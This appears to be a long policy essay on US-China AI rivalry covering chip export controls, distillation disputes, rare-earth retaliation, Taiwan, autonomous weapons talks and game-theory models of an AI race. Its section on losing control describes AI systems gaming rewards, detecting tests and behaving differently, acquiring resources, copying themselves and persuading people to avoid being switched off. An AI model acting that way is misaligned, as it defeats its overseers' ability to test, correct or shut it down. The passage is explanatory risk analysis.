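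In January 2026 BIS moved the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing score, from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* lists the conditions, including adequate supply for American customers, testing in the United States and checks on who would use the chips. President Trump imposed a 25 per cent duty on such chips passing through the country, so the government would earn money from sales it had previously refused on security grounds.

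Licensing records later published by a House committee show that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026 (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)). The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. But BIS had marked the sales "Approved, not shipped". In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)), and Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping them. China had also pressed its companies to buy domestic chips.

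Chinese companies could still use American chips in other countries. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance that their foreign subsidiaries needed licences to buy advanced chips, amid doubts over whether some in places like Malaysia had been buying them without one (Quartz (2026)). Renting was harder to stop, because the chip stayed in a data centre that someone else owned. In November, BIS issued a rule on renting, which took effect on the 19th (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, or a group of linked ones, that provides more than 12 million points of processing performance (about 760 H200s) to companies from China or other embargoed countries. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

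The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the Commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is unusual. This followed a public quarrel in which the Treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department was slow to act against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that the Commerce secretary may have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing.

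American policy in 2026 thus seemed inconsistent. The government worried about Chinese companies renting 760 H200s while approving the sale of more than a thousand times as many chips. This makes some sense if the rented chips are newer models that China cannot buy. Even so, a provider can cut off access to rented chips if relations worsen, which is not possible with chips already in China.

### Have the controls slowed China?

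Chip production gives the clearest evidence that the controls have had an effect. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. Chris McGuire, a former American official who supports the controls, estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Huawei's output would provide 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese factories' lack of EUV machines fairly clearly explains the shortage. It may not last, though. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine and hoped to make working chips with it by 2028.

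The shortage is mainly evidence that the controls on chipmaking tools work. Limits on finished chips may help Chinese manufacturers, because customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia turn to Huawei. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. A government that wants to keep China short of computing power this year would restrict chip sales, but it has some reason to allow them if its aim is to keep Chinese chipmakers weak over the next ten years.

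Estimates of total computing capacity also suggest a large US lead, but they are less reliable than the production figures. In May 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI clusters and China 15 per cent, but its data covered only a tenth to a fifth of all capacity. It also counted clusters by location, so chips that Chinese companies rented in Malaysia did not count towards China's share.

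Smuggled chips are even harder to count. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Smuggling on that scale shows that buyers can get around the controls, but also that the controls restrict legal supply enough to make smuggling worthwhile. Megaspeed may be a much larger case. Johnson cites reports that it did $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, but the American investigation is still open.

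The gap between the best American and Chinese models is closer to what policymakers care about. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it had averaged seven months since 2023. In an earlier study, Epoch AI researchers found that better methods halve the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. According to the cluster figures, China has a fifth of America's capacity, so based on computing power alone it would need 2.3 halvings, or about 19 months, to match an American result. This calculation is crude because it assumes that each country gives the same share of its capacity to its best model. But the estimated gap is about a year shorter, which suggests that Chinese developers make up for having fewer chips in other ways, such as rented and smuggled hardware, skilled researchers, published research and copying.

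The seven-month gap doesn't show how much effect the controls had. Without them, China might have caught up, or it might still have been behind, since Stanford's AI Index found that private investors put $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024 and $9 billion into Chinese ones. There is no comparable China without the controls to measure against, and Washington changed its policy too often for a clean comparison of before and after.

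DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models surprised American investors in January 2025, shows how easily people misread single cases. It trained the underlying model on about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023. Its success therefore revealed a flaw in the 2022 export rule but provided almost no evidence about the later rules. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

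### Distillation

Some of the missing year may come from distillation, training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Toner stresses that the technique is ordinary. Google distils its large models to make cheaper ones, and academics use it in research. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 per account, which would not look very unusual for a busy programmer.

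In April 2026 the White House accused mainly Chinese groups of running "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai (Stan, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The agencies said the activity had begun by late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They described companies sending requests along many routes to hide them, and buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

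China rejected the charge. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited Chinese progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan (2026), *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral method that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The Commerce Ministry is right about the method, but that does not answer the complaint about hidden accounts and broken contracts.

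Evidence that a company queried Claude millions of times does not show how much the queries improved its own model. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling "theft via distillation" part of the reason for the rapid progress of Chinese models. Toner agrees that distillation helps but doubts that it is the main reason, because it supplies only training data, and a company using it still needs chips and skilled engineers. Distillation also better explains how a company could stay close behind the leading developers than how it could overtake them.

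Selling access to a model exposes a company's lead, which is a problem for the doctrine of national advantage. The Action Plan calls for the world to use American models, but any paying customer could copy them. Toner warns that stricter checks would also block legitimate users. She prefers measures that help against other threats too, such as sharing intelligence about attacks, because hackers and disloyal employees can take things that cannot be obtained through distillation.

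### Retaliation

China has chokepoints of its own. It produces about 98 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in radar and fast electronics. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States. The US Geological Survey had estimated that losing all Chinese supplies of both would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, just over 0.01 per cent of its output. China suspended the ban in November 2025.

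Rare earths gave China stronger leverage. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply, which manufacturers need for the magnets in cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export several of them, and the shortages threatened factories in Europe as well as the United States (Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). New American tariffs were the immediate trigger, so the chip controls were only partly responsible.

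The exchange that autumn was more clearly about export controls. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted ones, and on 9 October China announced much wider limits on rare earths and magnets. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended its October limits and the United States suspended its rule for a year (Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025)). China had used its control of one input to win relief from controls on others. This largely fits SCSP's account of bargaining power, although SCSP had hoped that America would have the leverage.

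The truce now runs to 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after BIS announced the November rule and left their dispute over chips unresolved, though earlier meetings had produced an agreement to communicate better about AI risks (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Neither government can easily carry out its biggest threat, cutting off supplies, because that would hurt its own exporters and allies and push customers to find other suppliers, which would weaken the threat.

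### If Taiwan's factories stopped

The concentration that makes the controls possible also makes the industry fragile. A blockade, a war or a large earthquake in Taiwan could stop most of the world's production of advanced chips at once. Building and equipping a new factory can take several years, so stockpiles would run out long before replacements opened.

Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion in the first year, a tenth of the world's output. That is a thousand times the White House's estimate of the damage from NotPetya. Taiwan's economy would shrink by 40 per cent, China's by nearly 17 and America's by nearly 7. A blockade without a war would reduce world output by about 5 per cent. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of activity at risk, before counting sanctions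 or wider financial effects. These figures include disrupted trade and finance as well as missing chips, so they overstate the effect of losing the chip factories alone. On the other hand, both predate much of the recent boom in spending on AI data centres.

Analysts disagree about whether the chip controls make a crisis over Taiwan more likely. If China cannot buy Taiwan's best chips, it has less to lose from their destruction. But China still imports huge numbers of less advanced Taiwanese chips, and its claim to the island is much older than the chip industry. The military balance probably matters more than the controls to Beijing's decision about whether to use force, and it is the part of the doctrine of national advantage most directly relevant to preventing a war.

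TSMC has pledged to invest $165 billion in Arizona, where it began making advanced chips in late 2024. More factories abroad would reduce the global damage if production in Taiwan stopped. Taiwan is best placed to supply this backup capacity, but doing so would reduce other countries' stake in protecting Taiwan, so its government has reason to keep the newest production at home.

### AI nationalism and resilience at home

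Susan Ariel Aaronson, a trade scholar at George Washington University, criticised this kind of policy in *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (2024). She uses the term "AI nationalism" for measures that hamper other countries' AI, intentionally or not, but not for measures that build up a country's own. She argues that AI nationalism may backfire and could split the world into countries with AI and countries without it.

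The November 2026 rule fits her description. It exempts many sales to American-owned companies in the five added countries, so a Malaysian data centre may need a licence for chips that an American-owned competitor in the country can buy without one. Malaysia bears this burden because other people may have diverted chips through it. Her warning about backfiring has more mixed support, because the controls increased demand for Chinese chips but Chinese factories remain far behind. Her criticism also doesn't rebut the argument from deterrence, since an American official who believes that AI will decide the next war will accept some unfairness to Malaysia.

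Jackson (2026) takes a middle position in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the government. He accepts that countries are competing but argues that they should count the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. He compares developing advanced AI to a sprint and putting it to use to the marathon that follows, and argues that a country that loses the sprint can still win the marathon if it handles the damage better.

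Suppose two countries each gain 100 a year from advanced AI once they have it. The leader loses 60 of that each year to accidents and disruption, while a follower that starts two years later loses only 40. The leader is 80 ahead when the follower starts, but the follower closes the gap by 20 a year and catches up after four years. If the leader uses its two years to block the follower or to become more resilient, the follower may never catch up. A lead of seven months might be worth little, because at the same rates the follower would catch up in just over a year.

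Jackson's argument gives governments a self-interested reason to build resilience. A country keeps most of the benefit of its own backup systems and trained emergency staff, so free riding is a smaller problem than it is with a treaty, and preparing for accidents does not threaten anyone. Resilience would not replace Taiwan's chips or repair permanent damage, and Jackson notes that countries can also be hurt by others' irresponsible use of AI. But a company that contains a failure quickly is less likely to pass it on to its partners, including those abroad. Yet in a 2026 Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five companies already using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

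## Drones, autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

The United States can restrict advanced chips because only a few companies make them. Small drones are harder to restrict because their motors, cameras and radios are ordinary consumer goods. Armies and armed groups on several continents now build weapons from these parts.

The operator of a remotely piloted drone watches through its camera and decides when to attack. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Its user may set only a search area and a description of the target, as The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* explains. Autonomous weapons don't have to use AI. Israel's Harpy, designed decades ago, circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives on the source. Journalists often fail to distinguish autonomous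 weapons from remotely piloted drones. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, writes of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars, although people choose the targets for most of those drones.

Some military systems come close to being autonomous weapons. Many Ukrainian drones lock on to a target that the pilot has picked and steer themselves for the last few hundred metres, so jamming cannot stop them. Other systems recommend targets for officers to approve. The US military reportedly aims for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian. A person would still approve every strike, but if twenty officers shared that work, each would have 72 seconds per decision,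 which leaves little time to question the software.

### How drones spread

Ukraine's defence ministry bought about 1.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025. An FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars, and its pilot steers it using a video headset. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence research institute, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, even though 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's FPV drones missed their targets. At $500 per drone, each hit costs $1,250 to $2,500, a tiny fraction of the price of a tank. Russia relies more on long-range drones, and sent over 800 drones and decoys into Ukraine in a single night in September 2025.

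Armed groups also use drones. The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, attacked more than 100 merchant ships with drones and missiles between November 2023 and January 2025, sinking two and killing four sailors. In Sudan's civil war, the army blamed the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces for drone strikes on Port Sudan's airport and fuel depots in May 2025.

The main international agreement on drone exports is the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that the G7 countries set up in 1987 and that now has 35 members. Members have agreed to refuse almost all exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. FPV drones fall far below this threshold, carrying a kilogram or two for perhaps 20 km. Iran's Shahed-136 flies much further than 300 km, but with a warhead of only about 50 kg, so members would judge a sale case by case. Neither Iran nor China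 is a member, and China sold armed drones to several Middle Eastern countries while the United States was refusing to.

Controlling drone parts is no easier. Ukrainian intelligence took 52 components out of one Shahed drone and found that 13 American companies had made 40 of them, CNN reported in 2023. Requiring a licence for every such part would burden a huge civilian trade to catch the few thousand units a drone factory needs. China might control parts better than most countries could, since it makes most of the world's small drones. It tightened its rules on drone parts in 2024, but both armies in Ukraine still rely on Chinese components.

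### Documented dangers and conjecture

Most damage from drones stays inside the war zone, but three claims might still bring them into the argument about shared risk.

The know-how for building drones cannot be recalled once it spreads. Iran sold Shaheds to Russia in 2022 and then helped it build a factory for them, and in 2025 the United States sent its own copy of the Shahed, which costs about $35,000, to the Middle East. But the harm is not always permanent, because a particular design loses its advantage within months or years, much as the leaked EternalBlue tool did. Defenders learned to jam FPV drones, attackers replaced the radio link with fibre-optic cable, and Ukraine now builds cheap drones to ram other drones.

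Autonomous targeting should spread even more easily than airframes, since it is largely software. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Security Council in November that military AI was within reach of armed groups as well as states, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). There is little public evidence of its use. UN experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a link to an operator, had hunted retreating fighters in Libya, but they did not establish that the drones were choosing their own targets at the time. Even activists describe such strikes as isolated, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

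A second claim concerns escalation between automated systems that react faster than people can. Suppose two opposing systems each answer an attack with 1.5 times the force, and each answer takes half a second. After ten answers, or five seconds, the attacks are about 58 times as strong as the first. If each system instead answers with 0.8 times the force, the attacks shrink to about a tenth of their original strength. Speed determines whether anyone has time to intervene, not whether the attacks grow or shrink. If commanders took ten minutes over each answer, they would have 100 minutes to stop the exchange.

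This remains conjecture, because no conflict is known to have escalated in this way. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, calls it a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and American share prices plunged, then largely recovered within an hour. Nobody can halt two armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading. In a war game that RAND published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended, though the result of a single game depends heavily on its players and rules. Automated weapons have made fatal mistakes in real conflicts. In 2003 an American Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile and shot it down, killing both crew, but the British were allies and did not fire back.

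The third claim, that drones damage infrastructure that several countries use, has the strongest evidence of transboundary harm. Trade through the Suez Canal fell by about half in early 2024 as ships avoided the Houthis, and Egypt's president put the year's lost revenue at around $7 billion. In November 2025, naval drones damaged a mooring at a Russian port that handles about four-fifths of Kazakhstan's oil exports. Kazakhstan, which has no part in the war, protested to Ukraine.

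The most worrying case is Chernobyl, where a drone pierced the steel shelter over the reactor that exploded in 1986. Ukraine blamed Russia for the February 2025 strike, which Russia denied. More than 40 donors had helped pay for the shelter, which is meant to keep radioactive dust in for a century. Radiation outside stayed normal, but in December the International Atomic Energy Agency found that the shelter could no longer confine the material as designed. The damage so far is expensive but repairable, while a large release of dust might be irreversible.

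None of these attacks required a weapon that picks its own targets, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would have done little about the best-documented harm to bystanders. The strongest reason for such a treaty is to protect people inside the war zone.

### The week in Geneva

Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 members. The treaty regulates each type of weapon in a separate protocol, and last banned a whole class of weapon, blinding lasers, in 1995. In 2023 members asked an expert group to draft elements of an "instrument", a word that leaves open whether the result would be binding. Support for opening negotiations on the group's draft grew from 42 states in September 2025 to over 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*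 (2026). In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defined the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The CCW's review conference, which opened on 16 November, had to decide what to do with the draft. An Irish-led group of 50 states wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Ireland, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol within a year. On the first day Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

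*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the main proposal changed from there. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the result matches the news agencies' reports.

| Time | What states would do by 2028 |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to spell out existing law |
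| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2 am | Negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, its legal force undecided |
| Saturday, 3:30 am | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Members adopted the last version. The expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, before states decide whether to make it binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports Russia's objections that the laws of war already cover these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had been stalling in bad faith while the Americans looked for a compromise. Both countries kept a veto over any binding rule.

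Other states' positions are less clear. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reports, France and Germany were among the states that called for a negotiating mandate in October and among those that favoured a non-binding agreement in November. China said it was willing to consider a new protocol, but a government risks little by saying so if it expects Russia to block one.

That is one effect of the consensus rule, under which the CCW adopts a decision only if no member objects. Campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument or open to one, but a single refusal was enough to block them. Agreement is hard to reach even without a determined opponent. If each of 128 members independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be only 28 per cent. The threat of a veto also changes the text before anyone uses it, because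 supporters give up phrases to avoid ending with nothing. The consensus rule does have a purpose, though. Military powers join a body more readily if it cannot outvote them, and any rule it adopts is worth more if those powers have accepted it.

The UN General Assembly decides by vote. In autumn 2026, 163 states, more than four-fifths of the membership, supported its resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the few that voted against a similar text the year before. These resolutions are not legally binding, but the Assembly can also adopt treaties. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters then took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

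### For and against a ban

The military case for autonomy rests mostly on Ukraine's experience. Jamming is a major reason FPV drones miss, and a drone that can recognise its own target needs no radio link. Better aim can also spare civilians, since a shell or drone that misses a truck may hit a house. Defenders facing hundreds of drones in one night cannot have a person examine each one. Since around 1980, warships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles.

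The other argument is that rivals would cheat. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same machine running different software, and an army could install the forbidden version just before a battle. Nobody can tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person approved its last attack, whereas outsiders can see a destructive anti-satellite test from the ground. Because cheating would be so hard to detect, Harstad's rule requires more patience than a government at war is likely to have.

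Supporters of a treaty answer that few of them want to ban all autonomous weapons. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed prohibiting weapons whose effects users cannot predict and weapons that target people, and limiting the rest by type of target, area and duration. A gun that shoots down missiles would remain legal. The committee also disputes the claim about precision, because a weapon can accurately hit a farmer it has misidentified as a soldier. It is then unclear whether the commander, the soldier who set up the mission or the software company should be held responsible for the death.

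Their reply on cheating is weaker. A treaty would deter open sales, shape training and give courts a rule to apply afterwards, but it wouldn't reveal a secret software update. The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects helps a little, because investigators can see what a weapon hit.

### Treaties without the major powers

After the conference, ICRC (2026) renewed its call for binding rules, and Løvold concluded that states would have to pursue them outside the CCW. States have done this twice before. When CCW talks produced only weak limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to write a ban, and 122 countries signed it 14 months later. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and had an agreed text in 15 months. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the second treaty, cited that pace in November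 when she dismissed an American proposal to take five years over a mandate. Both negotiations moved quickly largely because the main objectors did not take part.

The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Even so, members of the landmine treaty destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and recorded annual casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,400 in 2013. The stigma against these weapons evidently also influenced some countries that didn't join. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991 and spent billions of dollars clearing other countries' minefields. Its last manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016, when many investors and customers no longer wanted them.

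The landmine ban has weakened under threat. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine, and recorded casualties worldwide were back above 6,000 in 2024. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the landmine treaty, citing the danger from Russia, which never joined.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would face that pressure from the start. Armies that gave up landmines already saw them as an old weapon of limited value, but many expect autonomy to matter more every year. Ukraine told the Geneva conference that it was open to a new protocol. It had also joined the landmine treaty, but in July 2025, in the fourth year of Russia's invasion, it announced that it was suspending its obligations under that treaty.

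## The race to build more capable AI

If developers lost control of a very capable AI system, they would endanger their own country along with everyone else's, whereas a drone mostly harms the enemy it was sent to attack. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) count loss of control as one of three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The other two, familiar from earlier arms races, are that a country may lose the race and that the race may start a war. Loss of control differs from both because it would harm the winner as well as the loser. Theorists who have modelled such races disagree about whether a danger shared by all the racers would slow them down.

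### How developers could lose control

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, but the reward is only a rough measure of that behaviour, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Rendall and colleagues add that training reveals little about why a system behaves well, since many goals can produce the same good behaviour. Once in use, a system might act on a goal its developers did not intend. Tests give only limited reassurance because leading models can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

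Computing power, money and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal might try to acquire them and to keep people from switching it off. It would not have to be hostile, or even conscious, to do this. It could copy itself to other computers or persuade people to leave it running. Nobody knows of a system that has permanently escaped human control, although AI agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026.

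A permanent escape by an AI system would combine every kind of harm described in the argument about shared risk. Copies of the system could cross borders as easily as NotPetya did and disrupt many connected systems at once. The harm would also be irreversible if the system could defeat every attempt to undo the escape.

### Cutting precautions to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race. In the model, each team chooses once how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, the fastest team wins, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster.

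Suppose full precautions would delay a team by ten months and remove all danger, and each month of precautions it skips adds ten percentage points to the risk of disaster. Two teams know each other's positions, and each considers defeat as bad as disaster. The team that is behind will drop every precaution, because losing safely is no better for it than disaster. If the leader is three months ahead, it can take three months of precautions and still win, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. A six-month lead would cut that to 40 per cent. Less hostility could have the same effect. If each team thought a safe victory by its rival was half as good as its own, the leader could take six months of precautions with a lead of only three, because the other team would rather lose to a fairly safe rival than win recklessly.

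This supports one argument for national advantage, that a lead gives a developer time to be careful. But *Racing to the precipice* also found that more teams, more enmity between them, and more information about rivals can increase the danger. A team that learns it is slightly behind knows that cutting precautions slightly would put it in front.

Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that a disaster is no worse for a team than total defeat. Later models drop that assumption, which matters a great deal if the disaster might be human extinction.

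### A game between two states

Suppose two states each choose whether to race or to pause until they can build the AI safely. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C to each state. Each state that races adds an independent 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A state that races against a pausing rival wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both states make the same choice, they are equally likely to win.

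If both pause, each expects 0.5. A state that breaks the pause expects 0.85 − 0.15C, which is more than 0.5 only if C is below 2.33.

If the rival is already racing, a state that pauses cannot win but still bears the rival's risk, so its expected payoff is −0.15C. If it races too, the chance that both projects turn out safe is 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.7225, and its expected payoff is 0.7225/2 − 0.2775C. Racing is better only if C is below 2.83.

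| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Rival pauses: pause or race | Rival races: pause or race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 or 0.55 | −0.30 or −0.19 | Both race |
| 2.5 | 0.50 or 0.48 | −0.38 or −0.33 | Both race or both pause |
| 4 | 0.50 or 0.25 | −0.60 or −0.75 | Both pause |

If both states put the harm from a catastrophe at 2, they are in a prisoners' dilemma. At 2.5 they have a coordination problem. At 4, each does better to pause whatever its rival does, so they need no treaty. A shared danger can therefore stop a race if both states consider the catastrophe bad enough.

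"Bad enough" here means bad enough compared with defeat. A government that sees defeat as almost as bad as extinction has a C close to zero and will race. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control for the same reason.

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI development has the structure of a prisoners' dilemma, and judges it harder to coordinate than past arms control on most of eight criteria. He makes the argument conditional on the payoffs. This condition is necessary because, in the game, the same two states with the same technology are no longer in a prisoners' dilemma once they think the loss from a catastrophe exceeds 2.33.

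### A leader that pauses and a laggard that does not

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, analyse a similar choice but allow one state to start ahead. Racing improves a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. Only the winner's choice affects safety, so two racers create the same 15 per cent risk as one. Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations:

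| Name | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both states pause |
| Preemption | Both states race |
| Trust | Both pause or both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

In their formulas, the Trust situation can cover a wide range of C. If two equal states compete for everything and are fairly sure how to build the technology, a mutual pause becomes stable once C reaches about 1.6, but a mutual race stays stable until C is about 8.9. It therefore takes a much stronger fear of catastrophe to stop a race than to prevent one. Extra speed is less likely to decide the race when the states are less sure how to build the technology, so doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

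Subversion is relevant to the hope that a leader will use its lead to be cautious. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, and C is 2. The leader pauses, because it still has a 62 per cent chance of winning against a laggard that races. The laggard races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The leader's caution cuts the overall risk of catastrophe from 15 per cent, if both raced, to about 6 per cent, even though the laggard still races.

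Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their affiliation doesn't affect the algebra, but the result depends on the 15 per cent risk they chose. They also acknowledge that the race in their model ends as soon as one state succeeds. In reality the loser might go on to build its own unsafe system, so the danger would remain even if the winner were careful.

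### When the shared cost cancels out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He considers a state that could deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most mental work at least as well as people. The state compares being first with being second.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the AI has an 85 per cent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each state 1,000. The state that deploys first expects 85 − 10 − 150, or −75. The second wins nothing but bears the same risk, so it expects −150. Going first is better by 75. If the catastrophe would cost 10,000, the states expect −1,425 and −1,500, and going first is still better by 75, because both bear the same expected loss from catastrophe. Tan calls the range in which states deploy even though they expect a loss the "suicide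 region", which widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

The two-state game gives the same result if a second racer adds no risk. If its rival is racing, a state then expects 0.425 − 0.15C from racing and −0.15C from pausing, so racing is better however large C is. If both states are pausing, the first to race does add risk, so a state gains from breaking the pause only if C is below 2.33.

That difference limits what Tan's result can establish. Both of the payoffs he compares are for cases in which somebody deploys the AI, and neither covers the case in which both states hold back. His argument is therefore a better explanation of why one state finds it hard to leave a race than of why two states could not agree to stop. Tan draws a similar contrast with a RAND model in which states choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can be stable.

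Tan's analysis of overconfidence is more troubling. Two rivals may each believe that their own AI would be the safer, though at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose a state believes that its own AI would be 85 per cent safe but its rival's only 75 per cent. Letting the rival go first would now add 100 to its expected losses, so the advantage of going first rises from 75 to 175. This extra incentive grows with the severity of the catastrophe, so the people most afraid of AI may race the hardest. Tan notes that the heads of several AI companies have justified their work in these terms.

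Tan also doubts that a limited disaster would serve as a warning. It might convince states that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that cost cancels out. A disaster would help only if it led to rules that changed the payoffs, such as making developers forfeit a deposit if they deployed AI without a safety certificate. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice what a catastrophe would cost one state, which Tan concedes nobody could pay. The alternative is to share the prize. In the example above, the second state would have to receive about 48 per cent of it before the first would wait as long as their joint interest requires.

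### Racing, pacing or either

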